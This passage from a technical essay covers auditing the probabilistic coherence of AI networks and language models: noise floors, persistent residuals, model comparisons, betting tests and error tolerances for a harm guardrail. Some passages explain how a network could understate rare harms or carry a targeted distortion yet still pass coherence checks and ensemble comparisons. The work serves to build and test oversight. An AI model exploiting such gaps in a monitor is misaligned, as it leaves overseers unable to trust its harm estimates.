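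Some of the disagreement between the two routes may come from the length of the lists rather than from the hierarchy. On that data set, the direct question has 150 options and each conditional question has 15. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev with lists of different lengths. Every added option changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by more than repetition alone would, and the distortion grew each time the list doubled. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect but lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. Joy acknowledges that the wording, the number of options and their order all changed at once.

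*JevBench* (2026) separates the two causes. Some of its tests keep the list fixed and compare different events, while others keep the events fixed and change the list. In the second group, the odds between two options should stay the same when an unrelated third option is added, because each answer is a probability given that one of the listed options is correct. The suite also checks "and" questions against bounds instead of an exact value. The probability that all of n events happen must be at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), and at most the smallest of them. These checks need fewer questions but miss more incoherent answers. With 0.50 for rain and 0.45 for wet grass, any answer from 0 to 0.45 for both is acceptable, so the network's 0.36 passes.

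The wording of the questions could account for part of Jev's residuals. Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases, but two of their questions, "not X" and "Y or Z", describe the same event. Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, which is nearly as large as the residual on the negation check. They also cite a separate audit on sorting texts by topic, in which Jev's negation residual was 0.016, no larger than the change produced by rewording a question.

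## Separating incoherence from noise

Every audit needs to compare the measured residual with a noise floor, just as Jev's negation residual was compared with the effect of rewording a question. The noise floor is the residual that repetition, rewording, sampling and rounding would produce even if the network's underlying answers were coherent.

### Measuring the noise floor

Errors in single answers combine into an error in the residual. In the running example the residual is c − ab, where a, b and c are the answers for rain, for wet grass given rain, and for both. If the three answers vary independently with standard deviations s<sub>a</sub>, s<sub>b</sub> and s<sub>c</sub>, the variance of the residual is about

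s<sub>c</sub>² + b² s<sub>a</sub>² + a² s<sub>b</sub>².

If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.02, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.025, so a residual of 0.06 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero. The auditor can also run the whole query set many times and measure the spread of the residuals directly, which works even if the errors are correlated.

Some networks return the same number every time, so repeating a query shows no noise. Language models often give different answers to the same query, even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next word. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists floating-point arithmetic and unannounced model updates among the causes. Because a provider may also store an answer and return it again, the paper recommends switching this off or adding a unique identifier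 to each prompt. Auditors should also spread the repeats over several days. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that averaging repeated answers assumes the model's behavior is stable over time. If it isn't, the average depends on when the auditor asked.

Repeating a single wording captures only part of the noise. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of language models that grade text, found that rewording the instructions reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks. The drop in the agreement score ranged from 0.034 to 0.181. Suppose that the choice of wording shifts a residual with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that repeated queries with the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. With nine queries, the standard error of the average is 0.031 for one wording asked nine times, 0.019 for three wordings asked three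 times each, and 0.012 for nine wordings asked once each.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that confidence intervals based on repetition alone become less reliable as an evaluation adds questions, because the error from the choice of prompt or grading model doesn't shrink. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety data, the choice of grading model explained 43.8% of the variance, while wording explained less than 0.5%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study that varies every factor, followed by a full study that devotes its queries to the factor that contributes the most variance.

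A network that samples needs a new random seed for each repeat, and the seed can have a large effect. Reason and colleagues measured the incoherence of BART, a model that adds up many small decision trees and estimates them by random sampling, by comparing its predictions before and after an update with new data. When they refitted it to the old data with fresh seeds, the squared discrepancy was 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as the one from the update, so most of BART's apparent incoherence was random error in its sampler.

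Rounding needs a bound instead of a measurement, because repetition doesn't reveal it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models mostly stated their confidence in multiples of 5%. If a network does this, each answer can be off by 0.025, and the residual in the running example by up to

0.025 × (1 + 0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 0.053.

On that grid, the network would have output 0.35 instead of 0.36 for rain with wet grass. The residual would be 0.05, which rounding alone could produce. For example, the coherent outputs 0.524, 0.624 and 0.327 round to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35.

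*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models to turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, the word back into a number. A model that uses only a few distinct numbers makes some error on this round trip even if it is consistent, so the paper introduces baselines to separate that error from inconsistency. A coherence auditor can similarly round known coherent answers to the values the network uses and measure the residuals that rounding alone produces.

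Noise also depends on the probability being judged. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the variance of repeated judgments was greatest for middling probabilities and decreased as the probability approached 0 or 1. A noise floor measured near 50% is therefore too high for rare harms, and an auditor who used it for them could mistake a real distortion for noise.

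Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove every effect of sampling either. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths discuss, a person imagines N cases, counts the x cases where the event happens, and answers (x + β)/(N + 2β). The constant β pulls answers toward one half. The average answers for an event and its negation still add up to 1, but those for three exclusive events that cover all the possibilities add up to (N + 3β)/(N + 2β), or 1.08 for N = 10 and β = 1.

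### Persistent and noisy residuals

The most common summary, the mean absolute residual, includes noise as well as incoherence. If a residual varies normally around zero with standard deviation σ, its absolute value averages 0.80σ. A coherent network with σ = 0.075 therefore has the same mean absolute residual as a network that is off by exactly 0.06 on every query set. Using more query sets makes the mean more precise but does not distinguish the two networks.

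Potash separates them by asking each query set in three wordings. For query set i and wording k, the residual is r<sub>ik</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ik</sub>, where μ<sub>i</sub> is the part that stays the same across wordings and e<sub>ik</sub> is noise with variance σ². The calculation has two steps:

1. Take the variance of the three residuals in each query set and average it over all query sets. This estimates σ².
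2. Average the three residuals in each query set, square the result, average the squares over all query sets, and subtract σ²/3. The square root is the persistent residual, or zero if the difference is negative.

The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy values still has variance σ²/3, and squaring makes that look like a real violation. Two sets of residuals show the effect, in probability units:

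| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Noise | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Network B | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.066 | 0 |

An auditor who used only the first wording would give both networks the same score. Estimates from a single query set are crude, so the method needs many query sets. Even then, setting negative values to zero biases the persistent residual upward when the true value is small. Potash therefore treats incoherence as persistent only if a 95% confidence interval, computed by resampling the query sets, excludes zero.

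The squared persistent residual is the sum of the square of the average μ<sub>i</sub> and the variance of μ<sub>i</sub> between query sets. If a network is always 0.05 too high, the first term is large and subtracting a constant fixes the problem, but no fixed correction works if the errors differ from question to question.

Potash asked each wording only once, so σ includes repetition noise as well as the effect of wording. Asking each wording several times would separate the two.

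### Seven models on the law of total probability

Potash applied the method to seven language models, none of which had the consistency training proposed for Scientist AI. Each question came with a short set of records, from which the model had to infer a hidden factor. In one case, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden factor is whether one particular source is careful or careless. The exact probability that this source is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the direct answer should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

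Other questions concerned faults in a machine, the effect of a treatment, and claims that several sources reported with varying reliability. Some stated every probability, and others used phrases such as "usually". All had exact answers that Potash could compute, so coherence and accuracy were measurable separately. Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The mean residual below covers 90 items in one wording, and the other columns cover 83 query sets in three wordings, all in log-odds:

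| Model | Mean absolute residual | Noise | Persistent residual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
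| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise. GLM's residuals scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several wordings would remove most of its incoherence. Gemini's residuals scatter around values other than zero, so asking again does not remove its incoherence. The intervals for the two models' persistent residuals overlap, so 83 query sets are too few to establish that Gemini's is larger. They are enough to show that Gemini's is not zero, but not that GLM's is not.

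Even the tie in the mean residual depends on the limits placed on answers before taking log-odds. Potash moved all answers into the range from 0.01 to 0.99. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, Gemini's mean residual rises to 0.37 because Gemini gave the most answers of exactly 0 or 1, while GLM's barely changes.

DeepSeek V4-Pro has a small mean residual but one of the larger persistent residuals. Its median residual is only 0.013, so it is nearly exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. A targeted distortion would produce this pattern, although nothing suggests that anyone planted one here.

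A single item can account for nearly all of a mean residual. In one query set, DeepSeek was asked for the chance that a battery keeps its capacity if someone charges it slowly, whichever production line it came from. It answered 0.6735, the raw rate among slowly charged batteries, even though its other answers correctly implied 0.605. The residual for that set was 0.30, but the other nine query sets of this type were almost perfect, so the mean was 0.030.

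For every model, most of the persistent residual came from differences between items rather than a bias shared across them. Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.14 too high relative to its other answers, and Gemini's were 0.11 too low, so a correction for this bias that helps one model would hurt the other.

Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent either. The two models with the lowest mean residuals used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning didn't make the answers more or less coherent.

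### Residuals and errors against the truth

Within every model, larger residuals tended to come with larger errors. The rank correlation between the absolute residual and the direct answer's error ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1. Some of these ratios are based on very few cases, including only two cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5.

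The residual and the error are linked partly by arithmetic. If the queried and implied answers are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth, so the residual is never larger than the sum of their errors. An auditor can therefore use the residual as a lower bound on that sum without knowing any true answers. But a small residual does not limit how large the errors can be, and even the query sets with residuals of at most 0.1 had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41.

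Whether the implied answer is closer to the truth varies by model. When the residual was large, the implied answer was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all the query sets, it was closer for only 39% to 49% of them, depending on the model. On questions with verbal descriptions, part of the measured error reflects how a model converts a word like "usually" into a number, which affects accuracy but not coherence.

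### Counting outcomes in simulated worlds

An auditor who can't repeat queries can assume a standard amount of noise. Paleka and colleagues do this in the second of their two scores, the frequentist metric. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports the fraction of simulations in which an event happens. Its answer for an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p)/n. If its errors on different questions are independent, its answers will break the laws of probability by small amounts, even though its model of the world is coherent.

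For an event with answer q and its negation with answer r, the score is

v = |q + r − 1| / √(q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)),

plus a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The imaginary forecaster's violation has a standard deviation of about √(q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)) / √n, so a score of v is v√n standard deviations from coherence.

Paleka and colleagues again take the pass mark from answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation, which here score 0.10/0.70 = 0.143. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when v√n exceeds 1.96, and v = 0.143 reaches this value at

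n = (1.96/0.143)² ≈ 188.

The pass mark is therefore the 5% test for a forecaster that simulates 188 worlds. The paper's appendix gives a slightly stricter mark, 0.129, which is the 1% test for 400 worlds. Under that mark, the pair 0.5 and 0.6 fails, and the pair 0.5 and 0.59 just passes.

Each law has its own formula, which they derive by adding up the variances of the answers involved. For the conditional check it is

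v = |ab − c| / √(ab[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + c(1 − c)),

which gives 0.06/0.617 = 0.097 in the running example. The example passes under either mark, and the 5% test would reject it only for a forecaster with at least 406 worlds.

Paleka and colleagues stress that n sets how strict the test is and that they did not estimate it from any forecaster. An auditor can estimate it from the spread of repeated answers. If answers near 0.50 have a standard deviation of 0.02, the equivalent number of worlds is 0.25/0.02² = 625. The running example is then 0.097 × √625 = 2.4 standard deviations from coherence, in line with the earlier calculation, and the 5% test rejects it. The standard pass mark is too lenient for a network this steady and would be too strict for a very noisy one.

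For two answers about the same event, the square of the frequentist score v is about twice the market-maker score, so the two scores nearly agree on which pairs fail. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini failed the negation check 61% of the time under the frequentist score and 58% under the market-maker score. The scores agree less on the law of total probability, where o1-mini failed 69% and 47% of the time, respectively. Near even odds, the frequentist threshold of 0.129 rejects total-probability residuals above about 0.08, while the market-maker threshold allows residuals up to about 0.10.

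Neither threshold protects against a network understating the probability of rare harms. If a network assigns a harm zero probability but gives it 1.6% when the question is reworded, v is still below 0.129 and the check passes.

### The incoherence ratio

The same split between systematic and random error works for the comparison that Reason and colleagues make between present and future predictions. To estimate the average future prediction, they repeat the following round many times:

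1. Draw some new data from the model's own predictions.
2. Update the model on those data.
3. Record how far the prediction moved.

For a coherent model the movements cancel on average. Let Δ be the average movement and V the variance of the movements around it. The incoherence ratio is

Ψ = Δ²/V.

For predictions over several outcomes or continuous quantities, Reason and colleagues use the kernel discrepancy to measure the movements.

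Suppose a network gives wet grass a probability of 0.45 and rain a probability of 0.50. It gives wet grass 0.60 when conditioned on rain and 0.20 when conditioned on no rain. The movements are +0.15 and −0.25, so their mean is Δ = −0.05, their variance is V = 0.04, and Ψ = Δ²/V = 0.0625. About 6% of the average squared movement is systematic drift, and the rest is a response to the data.

Dividing by V lets an auditor compare models whose predictions move by different amounts, and the measure needs no test data or known answers. However, its level depends on the problem, so a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. In tests on real data, the ratio for one simple regression method ranged from 0.008 to 0.12 across three datasets, though the ranking of models changed little.

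The estimate also needs a noise correction like Potash's, because the squared average over R rounds overstates Δ² by V/R. In the wet-grass example, this bias is 0.004 for ten rounds, which is larger than the true Δ² of 0.0025. Reason and colleagues subtract the bias and report negative estimates unchanged. For a model that updates exactly, the typical standard error of Ψ was 0.09 after ten rounds, 0.008 after 100 and 0.0007 after 1,000.

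Random noise in the update lowers the ratio because it increases V and leaves Δ unchanged. If the network's updated answers in the example also varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, V would double and Ψ would fall to 0.031, though the drift would be the same. To prevent this, an auditor can update the network twice on the same data with independent seeds, which isolates the part of V that comes from the data. Reporting Δ² alongside the ratio is also useful.

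### A betting test that can stop at any time

The ratio measures the size of the incoherence, but it isn't a reliable test of whether there is any, since near zero the estimate plus or minus two standard errors is not a valid confidence interval. For this, Reason and colleagues use an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. Before each round, the gambler looks at the average movement so far and bets that the next one will go the same way. The wealth then changes from W to

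W × (1 + λb),

where b, between −1 and 1, measures how far the prediction moved in that direction, and the stake λ, between 0 and ½, depends only on earlier rounds.

If the model is coherent, every bet is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every round and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. An ordinary 5% test doesn't guarantee this if the auditor checks it repeatedly and stops at the first significant result.

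If the auditor estimates predictions from samples, each round needs fresh samples of both the current and updated predictions. If a single sample were reused across rounds, its random error would look like a constant drift. The gambler would learn to bet on that drift and eventually reject a coherent model.

The test's speed depends mainly on the absolute size of the drift. In the wet-grass example, Reason and colleagues' bounds imply that the test needs roughly 170 to 340 updates, ignoring the rounds the gambler needs to learn the drift's direction. Halving the drift would roughly double that number. The test is slow because it scales each bet by the largest possible movement, which keeps it valid for any model.

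An auditor can test many points with the same updates, because each update changes the prediction at every point. The auditor can run a separate gambler at each point and reject coherence when the gamblers' average wealth reaches 20. If only one of 1,000 points is incoherent, the wealth of its gambler must reach about 20,000. Because wealth grows exponentially, that takes about 3.3 times as many updates as testing the point alone. Multiplying the wealths instead of averaging them would be invalid, because they depend on the same updates.

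### Results on approximate models

Reason and colleagues first tested Gaussian processes, which predict smooth functions and have a known exact answer. Sparse versions summarize the data with a few points, and more points give a better approximation. With the summary points held fixed, the ratio fell from 0.124 with 10 points to 0.012 with 24. The test never rejected the exact model.

They also trained a transformer on functions drawn from the same prior, which makes it an amortized inference network. Its ratio was 0.013, about the same as the best sparse version with fixed points. But within 1,000 updates, the test rejected the transformer on 99% of the 200 tasks and the sparse version on only 38%. The ratio measures drift relative to how far predictions move, while the test responds to absolute drift, so the test can need very different numbers of updates to reject two models with equal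 ratios.

TabPFN, a widely used amortized network for tabular data, was the most accurate model on seven of eight real datasets in one of its two configurations. On classification tasks, its median ratio was 0.071 in one configuration and 0.126 in the other. A Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution around its peak, had a median ratio of 0.004, so it was nearly coherent, but it was usually less accurate.

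TabPFN received only 128 updates on one split of each dataset because of the compute required, and the test never rejected coherence. This is weak evidence that TabPFN is coherent, since Reason and colleagues estimated that a rejection would take between 127 and 585 updates. When a test does not reject coherence, an audit should also report how many updates it used and how large a drift they could have revealed.

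### Incoherence that changes a decision

Some incoherence doesn't affect decisions. Reason and colleagues call a model action-coherent if replacing its present prediction with the average of its future predictions doesn't change its choice. Suppose a network puts the probability of wet grass at 0.45 now, and its future predictions average 0.40. A gardener who mows only if the probability is below 0.42 would not mow based on the present prediction but would mow based on the average. With a cutoff of 0.50, the gardener would mow either way.

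One set of experiments concerns choosing which data to collect. Several formulas for the value of new data are mathematically equal for a coherent model, so if two of them lead to different choices, the model can't be action coherent. With eight approximate models and 1,000 simulated problems, a formula based on entropy disagreed with one based on mutual information on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The two formulas never disagreed for an exact model. Agreement doesn't guarantee action coherence, because both formulas could be wrong in the same way.

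The incoherence ratio predicted how strongly a model's incoherence distorted the comparison between options, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. It did not predict the loss from a changed choice (correlation 0.01), which depended mostly on the model's accuracy. For example, a variational network (one that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution) and the amortized transformer both had ratios of about 0.010. But the formulas disagreed on 80% of the variational network's decisions and 26% of the transformer's, and the loss from a disagreement was about nine times as large for the variational network.

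Whether a choice changes also depends on how close the best two options are. The disagreement rate, pooled over models, was 74% when the gap between those options was smallest relative to the distortion and 6% when it was largest. An error that is the same for every option barely affects the choice, however large it is.

An auditor can apply the same check to the guardrail for Scientist AI by replacing the queried probability of harm with the implied one and seeing whether the decision changes. In the earlier example, with a probability of 0.0100 for silence, a shift of 0.0005 changed the decision. If the queried and implied probabilities are instead 0.05 and 0.04, the guardrail withholds the output either way, even though the residual of 0.01 is twenty times as large.

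## Setting the tolerance from approximation error

Repeating and rewording a question reveals noise but not approximation error. A network that has learned 0.36 where the exact posterior is 0.33 will keep answering about 0.36. A tolerance threshold has to allow for both this error and the noise floor. Let e be the largest error the network makes on any question in a query set. If the auditor knows e, they can calculate the largest score that such errors could produce, but estimating e is harder.

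### How large a loss an error can cause

For unconditional questions, the Dutch-book loss per unit of total stake is at most e. To prove this, let p<sub>i</sub> be the network's answer for event i and r<sub>i</sub> the exact posterior probability. If a bettor places stakes b<sub>i</sub>, the expected profit under the exact posterior is

Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub> (r<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> |b<sub>i</sub>| × e ≤ e.

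The first step holds because no answer is off by more than e, and the second holds because the stakes add up to at most 1. The profit in the worst world can't exceed the expected profit, so no set of bets guarantees a profit of more than e.

A larger loss therefore shows that at least one answer is more than e from the posterior. In the stock example from Andrews and Sarkar, the bettor was sure to win 0.0111, so at least one of the model's answers was off by 0.0111 or more, whatever the exact posterior was. For Mistral Small 3.2, the mean loss of 0.199 implies that the worst answer per stock-day was off by at least 0.199 on average. The loss never falls when the auditor adds events, so asking more questions can't weaken this evidence. A small loss doesn't show that every answer is within e of the posterior, since answers can be wrong in a mutually consistent way.

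The bound also holds for conditional questions, because the expected profit on a called-off bet is at most the stake times e times the probability of the condition. It is looser for these questions, because the loss can be smaller than the distance the answers must move to become coherent.

If an auditor uses the largest-stake loss, with a stake of up to 1 on each of n questions, the same argument gives a limit of n × e instead, so the tolerance must grow with the number of questions.

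### How errors combine in each law

Let a, b and c be the network's answers for rain, for wet grass given rain, and for both, and let α, β and γ be their errors. The exact values obey the product law, so c − γ = (a − α)(b − β). Rearranging gives the residual:

c − ab = γ − bα − aβ + αβ.

If no error exceeds e, the residual is at most e(1 + a + b) + e². In the running example this is 2.1e + e², which reaches 0.06 at e = 0.028, the distance to the coherent set given earlier. The network's answers could therefore come from an exact posterior of 0.528, 0.628 and 0.332, but no exact posterior is closer than 0.028 to all three answers.

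The same method works for the other laws. The table uses the answers from earlier sections. In the third row, s is the difference between the two conditional answers, 0.60 for wet grass given rain and 0.20 given no rain.

| Check | Largest gap if every answer is within e | Limit for e = 0.02 | Gap in the example | Smallest e that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement (0.55 for rain, 0.55 for no rain) | 2e | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
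| Product (0.50, 0.60, 0.36) | e(1 + a + b) + e² | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| Total probability (0.45 queried, 0.40 implied) | e(2 + s) | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| Joint built in two orders (total variation) | 4e | 0.080 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

In the total-probability check, the errors in the two conditional answers together contribute at most e, because their weights add up to 1. An error in the probability of rain matters only as much as rain changes the answer, which gives the term with s. This assumes that the probability of rain is not within e of 0 or 1. In the last row, each joint distribution multiplies two estimates. An error of e in each estimate moves the joint by at most 2e, so two joints can be up to 4e apart.

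The last column puts all the checks on one scale, unlike the residuals. If Potash's law of total probability has ten hidden states and the network answers a separate question about each state's probability, the limit is about e × (2 + the sum of the ten conditional answers). If the conditional answers average 0.5, the limit is 7e, compared with 2e for a complement. A single residual limit for every law would either flag ordinary approximation error on long query sets or miss large errors on short ones.

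For rare events, the error should be measured in log-odds, since an error limit of 0.02 in probability would let the network assign zero probability to a harm with a 2% chance. The Scientist AI guardrail compares two predicted probabilities of harm. If each is within ε of its exact value in log-odds, the difference between them is within 2ε of the exact difference. In the earlier example, the log-odds rose by 0.265, which is 0.015 above the threshold of 0.25. To guarantee that the exact posterior would lead to the same decision, ε has to be below 0.0075, which at these probabilities is an error of less than 0.0001 in probability.

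### Why average training loss does not limit the error on one question

Developers usually know the network's average loss and may want to use it to set e. With the log score, the excess loss on a question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the network's answer. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between the two is at most the square root of half this divergence. An average excess loss of 0.0002 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) therefore keeps the average total variation at or below √0.0001 = 0.01, but the total variation on individual questions can be higher.

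The inequality limits only the average. A question that makes up a share f of the training queries can have an excess loss of up to 0.0002/f. For one question in 10,000, that is 2 nats. If the exact answer is 0.5 and the network answers q, the excess loss is

−log 2 − ½ log(q(1 − q)),

which equals 2 when q(1 − q) = 0.0046, so q is about 0.005. The network can be almost certain that an even-odds event won't happen while every other answer is exact. This error of 0.495 adds only 0.00005 to the average total variation.

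Understating the probability of a rare harm adds less loss. If the network assigns 0.1% to a harm with a 1% chance, the excess loss is 0.0141 nats, so a budget of 0.0002 nats allows the same tenfold understatement on 1.4% of all questions.

Giving harm questions more training weight, as the Scientist AI objective does, tightens the limit on their error. With the log score, a question with 1% of the weight can have an excess loss of at most 0.02 nats. If the correct probability is 0.50, the network's answer then can't fall below about 0.40, but an error of about 0.10 is still large for one question.

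Training records don't include the excess loss either. They include the total loss, most of which comes from outcomes that nobody could predict. For an event with probability 0.30, predicting exactly 0.30 still gives an average loss of 0.611. The loss on one such question has a standard deviation of 0.39, so even an auditor who knew that average exactly would need about 3.8 million questions to measure an excess of 0.0002 with a standard error of the same size.

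### Comparing the network with exact answers

The most direct estimate of e comes from problems small enough for exact inference. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such problems Bayesian wind tunnels. In one of them, a hidden state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step, and the network must predict the next symbol. A standard algorithm calculates the exact prediction. Each sequence has its own transition and emission probabilities, so the network can't have memorized the answers.

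Researchers trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on sequences of 20 steps and compared the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty in bits, with the exact entropy. The mean error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50. An auditor who applied the 20-step error to sequences of 50 steps would underestimate the error by a factor of almost 400 and mistake ordinary error for a violation.

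A tolerance should use differences in probability rather than entropy, because answers of 0.30 and 0.70 have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that matching entropies don't in general imply matching distributions, and they also compared the full distributions. A coherence auditor should record the difference in probability for each question, as well as the average difference.

Errors can also differ between kinds of question that look similar. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) showed a transformer examples of an unknown function on a small set of symbols. To predict the next output, it had to judge whether the function belonged to a simple class or was arbitrary. When the simple class was functions that undo themselves when applied twice, the mean entropy error was 0.01 bits. The error was 1.28 bits for a transformer of the same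 size when the class was functions that shift every symbol by the same number of places, with the symbols renamed at random in each sequence. In that second task, three consistent examples should have raised the probability of a shift to 0.995, but the network's implied probability for the class was off by 0.92 on average. A single tolerance would be useless for at least one of the two tasks.

When the posterior can't be calculated exactly, a long run of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a chain of samples whose long-run distribution is the posterior, can replace the exact calculation. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) checked an amortized network this way, using four chains per task and up to a million retained draws per chain. On a set of tasks that also tested the chains, their error in the posterior mean was 0.00063 and the network's was 0.047,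 about 75 times as large, so the chains were accurate enough to measure the network's error.

These comparisons assume that the network is about as accurate on the checked problems as on the audited problems. That assumption is most doubtful for difficult questions, where exact answers are scarcest and the network is likely to be least accurate.

### Importance weights

If the auditor can calculate the prior and the likelihood, a network that returns densities can be checked on any dataset. The auditor draws values θ from the network's posterior q(θ | y) and gives each a weight:

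w(θ) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / q(θ | y).

The weights are the estimates of p(y) that the self-consistency loss compares. In the wet-grass example, they are 0.375 for rain and 0.50 for no rain. Multiplying the network's probabilities by these weights gives 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30 and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the exact probability of rain, 0.75, so the network's answer of 0.80 is off by 0.05. In the tasks with the MCMC references, the same reweighting cut the error in the posterior mean from 0.047 to 0.012.

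The correction fails when a few draws receive most of the weight. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, therefore use a diagnostic called Pareto k̂, which fits a standard heavy-tailed distribution to the largest weights and estimates how heavy the tail is. With more than about 2,000 draws, they accept the corrected answer if k̂ is at most 0.7 and run MCMC otherwise. An auditor can use the 0.7 cutoff to decide whether to trust the correction, then measure the size of the error by comparing the answers before and after it.

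Problems are most likely when the network's distribution has lighter tails than the posterior, because a rare draw from the tail then gets an enormous weight. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) notes that lighter tails are common with variational approximations, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. On one of its test models, the weights were so extreme that even an improved method gained accuracy only slowly. Networks trained with the log score more often produce distributions that are too wide, which the weights can usually correct if there are few unknowns.

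Like the self-consistency loss, the weights and k̂ can't reveal a peak of the posterior that the network never samples.

### Bounds from simulated data

Simulated data can solve this problem because the θ that produced each dataset is known. Drawing θ from the prior and then y given θ produces the same joint distribution as drawing y first and then θ from the exact posterior given y. The θ used to simulate y is therefore one exact draw from the posterior for that y.

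*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) bounds log p(y) from below and above. Moving samples from the prior to the posterior through intermediate distributions gives an estimate that is too low on average. Running the steps backward from an exact posterior draw gives one that is too high on average. The two estimates converge as the number of intermediate steps increases.

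Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, showed that the expected gap between the two estimates is also an upper bound on the sampler's error, measured as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the sampler's distribution and the posterior in both directions.

With no intermediate steps, the argument applies to the network itself. The average of log w(θ) over draws from the network is log p(y) minus the divergence from the network to the posterior. The average over exact draws is log p(y) plus the divergence from the posterior to the network. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves the sum of the two divergences. In the wet-grass example, this sum is (0.80 − 0.75) × 0.288 = 0.0144. Applying Pinsker's inequality in both directions shows that the total variation is at most half the square root of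 0.0144, or 0.060, compared with a true value of 0.05.

Each simulated dataset gives only one exact draw, so the result for a single dataset is very noisy and the auditor has to average over many datasets. This average can hide errors on a few datasets, as the average training loss does. The method also doesn't directly measure error on real data. Grosse, Ancha and Roy suggest fitting the model's settings to the real data, simulating new data with those settings, and measuring the error there. The auditor then checks that the algorithm behaves similarly on the real and simulated data.

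Simulation-based calibration takes less computation and needs no likelihood. For each of many simulated datasets, the auditor counts how many of the network's draws fall below the simulator's θ. This count is the rank of θ, and if the network is exact, every rank is equally likely. Li, Vehtari and colleagues warn that the usual form of this check also passes a network that ignores the data and returns the prior. In the wet-grass example, a network that always gives 0.50 for rain would pass because it rains half the time, but it would be 0.25 too low when the grass is wet and 0.17 too high when it is dry. Checking wet and dry cases separately exposes both errors. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) also recommends checking different regions of the data separately, since errors can cancel when pooled.

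### Retrained networks and reference networks

Training the network several times gives information about its error without a likelihood or an exact posterior. In *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) train several networks under the same conditions and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of their posteriors for the same observation. For two normal distributions with equal spread, a divergence of 0.005 corresponds to a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Large divergences show that training does not consistently produce the same posterior.

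Like a residual, disagreement gives only a lower bound on the error, since networks can agree on a wrong answer. Alvey and colleagues acknowledge this. Agarwal and colleagues trained their hidden-state transformer from five random seeds, and the five error curves nearly overlapped even on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training. The errors evidently came from the design or the training rather than the seed, so averaging the networks would probably not have removed them. An auditor who took the disagreement among such networks as e would set the tolerance too low.

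A distortion in the training data or the objective would also affect every retrained network. Comparing the networks would show agreement, which the auditor could mistake for evidence of accuracy.

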